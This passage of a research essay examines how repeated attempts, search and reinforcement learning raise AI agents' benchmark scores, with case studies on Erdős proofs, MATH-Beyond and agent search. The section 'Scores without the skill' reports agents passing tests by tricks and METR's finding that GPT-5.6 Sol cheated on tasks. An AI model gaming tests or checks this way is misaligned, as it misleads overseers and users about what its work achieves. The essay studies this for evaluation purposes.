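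The agents nevertheless kept improving with more attempts. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher joelbkr recalls that the team had expected the improvement curve to flatten soon. It seemed to bend slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but the bend disappeared with more data. Scores within a single attempt did typically level off, even on a logarithmic scale of time. A simple program could have avoided this plateau by starting a new attempt whenever the last one ended and keeping the highest score.

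joelbkr concludes that many benchmarks give agents too little labour to show what they can do. By adequate labour, he means enough tokens for the score to stop rising or, if cost matters, for the agent to cost more than a person doing the same task. For example, agents on PostTrainBench have ten hours to train a small model, but several stop after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tend to score higher. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, an agent spends a few dollars at most on work that would cost hundreds of dollars if a person did it.

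The argument is strongest for tasks like those in RE-Bench, where the agent can see its score and start again. For the other benchmarks, joelbkr mostly predicts what more tokens would do. A link between longer runs and higher scores could also arise because stronger models work for longer. He says it is unclear which kinds of task would not benefit from more tokens.

### Buying proofs

Mathematics has a checker with f close to zero. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so almost no wrong proof gets through. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used Lean to test whether models could prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. The checker also guards against cheating, such as changing a definition to make a conjecture trivially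 true.

Five models each made one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. The table includes every solution from both rounds.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
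|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, most of which went on failures. The successful attempts were cheap. Another 56 problems remained unsolved after 172 attempts.

The spending after the first round added only two problems, 548 and 571, which is even fewer than the rise from two to five suggests. Astra's price was unpublished when the first round ran, so Epoch AI calculated its spending at roughly half the eventual price, and its real budget was nearly twice as large as intended. Astra disproved the conjecture in problem 1 during that round, but doing so cost $405, which was over the limit, so Epoch AI left the result out of the official score.

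Three failures are weak evidence that Astra can't solve a particular problem, but the results for all 56 problems together are much more informative. If Astra had a one-in-three chance per attempt on even three of them, the chance of failing all nine attempts at those three would be under 3 per cent. Another attempt or two at each problem under the same conditions would therefore probably have solved few of them.

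The problems Astra did not solve may still be within reach of other systems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Astra solved five in Epoch AI's attempts. The costs of such successes are hard to compare because, as the mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out, people announce their successes and not their failures.

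A model cannot have memorised a complete published solution to an open problem, but the necessary ideas may not be new. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques. The requirement to use Lean may also hide some mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument and run out of money while formalising it. For another Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mainly because the standard library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

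### When a score gives no direction

Lean can identify an invalid step, but an unfinished proof gets no credit for a promising approach. If nearly every candidate scores zero, a search has no better candidate to build on and becomes a series of independent attempts. Similarly, someone opening a combination lock with four ten-position dials may need 10,000 tries if they learn only whether the lock opens, but at most 40 if they hear a click whenever a dial is right.

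Partial credit can provide the missing guidance, as the separate component scores did in EdgeBench's gravitational-wave task, but only if the partial score rises as the agent approaches the real goal. An agent that earns points for every valid line of a proof could produce thousands of valid lines without getting closer to proving the theorem.

A score can also arrive too late. In Harbour, the agent makes fifty decisions over fifty turns and then receives a single score. If it changed ten decisions since the last game and scored three points more, it cannot tell which changes helped. It could test them one at a time, but that would take ten games and could miss changes that help only in combination.

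Luck makes the problem worse. Suppose luck varies the score of each game with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the agent tries 30 equally good strategies once each. On average, the best score will be about 4 points above the true level. The search will store that strategy as a large improvement and build on it, even though it is no better than the others. Playing it several more times would expose the error.

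A search can get stuck even when the score is immediate and exact. In a variant of Harbour, the insurer charges a large flat fee, so insurance pays off only for a big fleet. The agent chooses how many ships to buy and whether to insure them. The table gives the score for each plan, which doesn't depend on luck.

| Ships | Score without insurance | Score with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
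| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 |
| 6 | 3 | 13 |

The agent starts with three uninsured ships and scores 6. At each step, it tries adding a ship, removing one, or switching insurance on or off, and it moves to the best of these plans if the score rises. Adding a ship or switching insurance on lowers the score to 5, and removing a ship lowers it to 4. The search therefore stops at a local optimum, a plan that no single change improves, although six insured ships would score 13.

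Buying a fourth ship and insurance together would raise the score to 8, and single changes from there would lead to 13. The agent could also start again from a different plan. Only two of the ten possible starting plans lead to the dead end: two uninsured ships and three uninsured ships. A search from a random plan therefore succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and at least one of two such searches succeeds 96 per cent of the time. But language models rarely start at random. If a model always opens with a small uninsured fleet, restarting will return it to the same dead end.

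Trying more variations cannot help if the model never proposes the right kind. An agent that never considers insurance can choose only among the five uninsured plans, the best of which scores 6. It will find that plan quickly, and then its score will stop rising, with no sign that a better plan exists. The same would happen in mathematics if a proof needed an idea that the model never produces. People can sometimes supply the missing idea in the prompt, but then the improvement doesn't come from search alone.

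### Scores without the skill

Searches also find flaws in the checker. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving a task properly and a 2 per cent chance of finding a trick that passes the tests. If it stops at the first answer that passes, that answer will be a proper solution only a third of the time. In an iterative search, the harness would also store the trick and prompt the model to develop it further, so a better search method could make the problem worse.

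Such tricks have also appeared on published benchmarks. Sun and colleagues report that their system identified Terminal-Bench solutions that the benchmark's own evaluator had wrongly passed. An agent's flawed work can also pass without any cheating, because tests rarely cover everything that matters. In earlier work, joelbkr and colleagues at METR found that project maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that incorrect programs that passed their tests were harder to read than correct ones. Some unexpected methods are within the rules, however, such as Astra's use of an overpowered card in Earthborne Rangers.

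In METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate, for a 50 per cent success rate, was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

The gap is so wide partly because a moderate amount of cheating can greatly change a time horizon estimate. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles. If cheating adds 20 points at every length, counting those attempts as successes raises the 50% success point by two doublings, which makes the horizon four times as long.

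Neither way of counting gives the model's true ability. The higher figure is too high if the model cheated on tasks it could not have solved, and the lower figure is too low if it cheated on tasks it could have solved properly. METR did not consider its June figures robust. A better estimate would require rerunning the same tasks with the shortcuts removed.

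## Whether training raises limits that attempts cannot

If an agent never considers insurance, its chance of success in Harbour, p, is zero in every game, so playing more often will not help. Training can change p, but how much this helps depends on where p starts. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the number of attempts needed, but someone with enough money and a good checker could have got the same result by sampling more. Raising p from zero, or from one in a billion, can let the agent succeed where no realistic number of attempts would have been enough.

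There is reason to doubt that the usual training method can do this. In reinforcement learning with a checker, a model makes several attempts at each practice problem, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Under GRPO, a popular version, each attempt gets credit equal to its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success (p = 0.001), all eight fail more than 99 per cent of the time.

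### How a trained model can lead and then trail

Suppose a test has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Before training, a model's chance p of solving a task in one attempt is 0.2 for each easy task and 0.005 for each hard one. Training raises p to 0.6 on the easy tasks but lowers it to 0.0001 on the hard ones, because the model now uses approaches that suit easy tasks much more often.

| Attempts per task | Coverage before training | Coverage after training |
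|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 75.8% | 60.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 63.8% |

The curves cross at about 14 attempts. The trained model can still solve the hard tasks, but it needs about 7,000 attempts for a 50% chance of solving each one, compared with about 140 before training.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, give a condition that guarantees such a reversal. Let G be the total gain in p on tasks that improved and L the total loss on tasks that got worse. If every improved task started at p₊ or above and every worsened task at p₋ or below, pass@1 rises and pass@k falls whenever

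1 < G/L < ((1 − p₋)/(1 − p₊))ᵏ⁻¹

In the example, G/L is about 122 and the fraction on the right is about 1.24, so the condition guarantees a reversal from 24 attempts onward. The curves cross earlier, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Ge and colleagues studied a method in which a stronger model guides a small one token by token as it writes answers. Training improved one-attempt results in all eight pairs of models they tested. With the largest number of attempts, up to 1,024, coverage fell in three pairs, all trained on mathematics, and rose in the other five.

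### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) brought the argument about reinforcement learning to prominence with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models (models before reinforcement learning) with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

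The table shows how this developed in one experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics. The scores are for 821 problems not used in training.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another comparison used the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. The base model could solve 23 of them, and its trained version could solve 19 of those 23. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school word problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Raising the trained models' temperature to restore variety in their answers did not close the gap with the base models, so reduced variety explains only part of the trained models' disadvantage.

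One exception to this pattern is MATH500, an easier set, where the base model did not overtake any of the trained versions. It solved 96.2 per cent of problems in 256 attempts, while versions trained with six different algorithms solved between 96.4 and 97.4 per cent. The base model's high score left little room for improvement.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) indirectly support this in *Scalable Power Sampling*. Without any training, they sampled from a base model in a way that favours complete answers the model already rates as highly probable. In several settings, this matched or beat reinforcement learning. Their method adds no new knowledge to the model, so similar gains from training don't require new knowledge either.

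Small differences in coverage after many attempts can mean very little, however. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised its single-attempt score by 2.1 points, while coverage at 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a set of 30 problems, that drop would mean solving one fewer problem.

The limit also does not apply to every kind of training. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. A model can learn solutions from another source that it would never produce itself.

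### Building new solutions from old parts

The strongest reply comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew all of the model's training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and received a reward only if it ended with the correct letter.

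On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a". Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but afterwards it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

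Training the model only to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well. The model also copied invalid steps in those attempts. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear mostly in failures.

The result is compatible with the earlier argument that a model learns nothing when every attempt fails. Most of the practice problems were short enough to solve without shortcuts, which gave the model successes to learn from. It could then apply what it had learned to harder problems.

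The effect can be very large. The agent that needed five unusual decisions succeeded once in 100,000 attempts. If it can practise each decision separately on easier tasks, and this raises each probability from 0.1 to 0.8, it succeeds about once in three attempts. Training has only made existing choices more frequent, but the agent can now complete a task that it could not have completed in any practical number of attempts. Much of the disagreement about whether training adds abilities is about whether to count this as a new ability.

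Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the model never reliably developed the shortcuts if its initial training had included few runs of consecutive reductions. They also repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Across four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts.

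The token limit made the problems in these experiments hard, so a longer attempt might have let the starting model solve some of them one rule at a time. The experiments show that training can overcome a limit that repeated short attempts cannot, but they do not show whether longer attempts could overcome it too.

The difficulty of the practice problems may explain why other experiments had different results. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) reports that a model trained with a curriculum, which controls what it practises as it improves, found solutions the base model had missed in 256 attempts. In the same experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning left average coverage slightly below the base model's.

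### A test made of failures

Mayilvahanan and colleagues built MATH-Beyond to test whether training extends what a model can solve. They started with 53,682 problems and removed those in formats that automatic checking handles badly, then those that a seven-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts. They drew a random sample from the rest and checked the answers with stronger models, which left 184 problems.

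They then listed the problems that each base model failed in all 1,024 attempts. Each base model therefore scores zero on its own list, so any listed problem that its trained version solves counts as extending what the model can solve. Forty-one problems were on all eleven base models' lists.

The trained models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested solved few of the problems. One was Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, from the ProRL project, whose developers had argued that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. Newer Qwen3 models did better, but the researchers suspected that the Qwen3 training data was closer to the test.

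Chance should bias such a test in favour of training. If a base model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 1,024 attempts 36 per cent of the time, but would solve the problem 64 per cent of the time in another 1,024. An unchanged model would therefore appear to have gained some abilities. A fair comparison would give the base model a second set of attempts and count only what the trained model solves beyond that. The trained models did poorly despite this advantage, which makes their results more convincing.

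### Agents that can search

Mathematics problems that a model answers in one go don't test a large part of what agents do. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may need one search to identify the director and another to look up that person. If it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts don't help unless it already knows part of the answer.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures success with k attempts of at most T rounds of searching each, written PASS@(k,T). It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one trained to imitate expert solutions to 200 problems, and one trained on the same problems with reinforcement learning. Each version made 64 attempts at every test problem at each value of T (0, 1, 2, 3 and 5).

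The table shows how many of the 100 problems in each category they solved at least once. The searches could take up to five rounds, and the mathematics problems allowed no searching.

| Category | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained by reinforcement learning | Lost by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Questions with two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
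| Questions where the second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the pattern was the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found. The original model was slightly better with one attempt, at 36.3 per cent against 33.5, but the model trained with reinforcement learning moved ahead after about four attempts and led by 4 points at 64 attempts. It led because it more often turned what it found into a correct answer. Extra rounds of searching did not explain the lead, since both models had nearly reached their best results with two rounds.

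Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do on dependent searches, but the evidence is thin. If training made no difference, six changes between solved and unsolved would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 about 22 per cent of the time. Combining both kinds of search gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time. But the net gain was 4 problems in each category, so the results don't show that dependent searches benefit more. The original model's 64 failures on a problem also don't show that it was unable to solve it.

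The difference between the two training methods is clearer. On dependent searches, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the model trained by imitation did not, while the imitation model solved only one that the other did not. Imitation made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a problem, it used an average of about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 after reinforcement learning. The experiment used one small model and ten paragraphs per question, so it is weak evidence about how frontier agents learn.

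### Trading training for inference

More training compute and more inference compute can sometimes replace each other. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had proposed international limits on training compute. Developers could get around such limits if a little extra inference compute could replace a lot of training compute. The analysis does not necessarily reflect the team's views.

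The estimate uses public test results collected by Artificial Analysis. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. The figure of 1.4 comes from a single comparison of the tokens needed to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

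Those two token counts differ by a factor of 14, not 25. The ratio in compute may be lower still, because models trained with less compute are often smaller and use less of it per token. If the larger model uses three times as much compute per token, the smaller model can process 14 times as many tokens with less than five times the compute. Both 14 and 25 fall within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier. That range is more useful than any single figure, especially since developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute.

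A model with less training can make up for it by using more tokens, but only until its scores level off. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, top scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens. That number has generally increased over time, which is consistent with newer models gaining more from large token budgets.

The gain from using more tokens also varies between tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests conversations that involve tools.

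An exchange rate between training and inference compute exists only if the smaller and larger models can reach the same score. On an unfamiliar task, the smaller model may level off far below the larger one, however many tokens it uses. More training compute may not help either if it is spent on data irrelevant to the task. The estimate also leaves out repeated attempts, and most of its benchmarks are in science and mathematics, which developers train for heavily. We therefore can't use it to predict how many practice games would have made up for a weaker model on Earthborne Rangers, if any number could.

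### Training during the task

A model can also be trained while it works on a task, which is called test-time training. The model generates practice data from the task, the training program uses that data to adjust the model's parameters, and the model tries again. This differs from keeping notes because the model itself changes, and from ordinary training because the practice data comes from the task at hand.

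Test-time training was prominent in the 2024 ARC Prize competition. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and must work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. A program can turn a few examples into many by rotating the grids or changing their colours. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes how the MindsAI team trained its model further on each private puzzle before answering it, and predicts that test-time training will become the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their original training. Two years later, Astra did almost perfectly on ARC Prize's newer games by reasoning and keeping notes, without changing its parameters.

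Test-time training can also use a score instead of worked examples. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), gpt-oss-20b wrote 64 candidate solutions at each step, starting from four earlier ones. A judge scored them, and the training program updated all the model's parameters. Each of the five completed runs took 40 steps, produced about 2,560 candidates, and generated between 7.6 and 17.3 million tokens. An agent can use that many tokens on one long task without any training, but this experiment also needed 16 Nvidia H200 processors to update the model. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which most commercial developers don't provide.

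Training on a single task can reinforce an agent's mistakes. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes agents that train on their own actions and observations during an attempt. When such an agent gets stuck, it repeats what has already failed and then trains on those repetitions. The proposed remedy gives repeated passages less weight. In Harbour, this might keep an agent from growing more committed to one route, but it would not by itself make the agent think of insurance. Like other reinforcement learning, test-time training does not improve the model when no attempt scores better than the rest.

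### General ability or practice at games

A pass@k curve cannot show whether a new model does better at an unfamiliar game because of greater general ability or because it trained on similar games, since both raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The best evidence would come from tasks that vary in how closely they resemble the suspected training data.

Suppose an older model averages 6 points at a public card game and 6 at a private game with quite different rules, and its successor averages 14 and 7. Most of the improvement is specific to the public game or games like it. Scores of 14 and 13 would suggest a broader ability, if the two games are equally hard to improve at. The Witness puzzles allow a similar comparison with ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 improved much less on the Witness puzzles.

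Another test is to change a rule in a known game. If Harbour's storms sank insured ships instead of uninsured ones, a model that had only learned to buy insurance would do worse than before, while a model that learns well should notice the change and stop buying insurance after a game or two. Researchers would need to change the rules in several ways, since a single change might happen to suit a model's habits.

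Transfer to a closely related task is weaker evidence. In 7 of 9 cases, Abdulsalam and colleagues' circuit model correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never required, but this shortcut had the same structure as those it had trained on. By contrast, training on searches did not improve Zhai and colleagues' agent at mathematics. Training on a few card games could likewise help only with other card games.

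If training on many games has taught a model how to practise, it should gain more from practice even in games unlike those it trained on. Researchers should therefore compare learning scores as well as first scores.

A developer could settle the question for its own model by training two copies the same way, except that only one trains on card games. Both would then play Earthborne Rangers, some unrelated private games and versions with altered rules, with and without practice. If the copy that hadn't trained on card games learned just as much from practice, targeted training could not explain the improvement. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a closed model, but they can keep writing new games and test each model on them before its developer has seen them.
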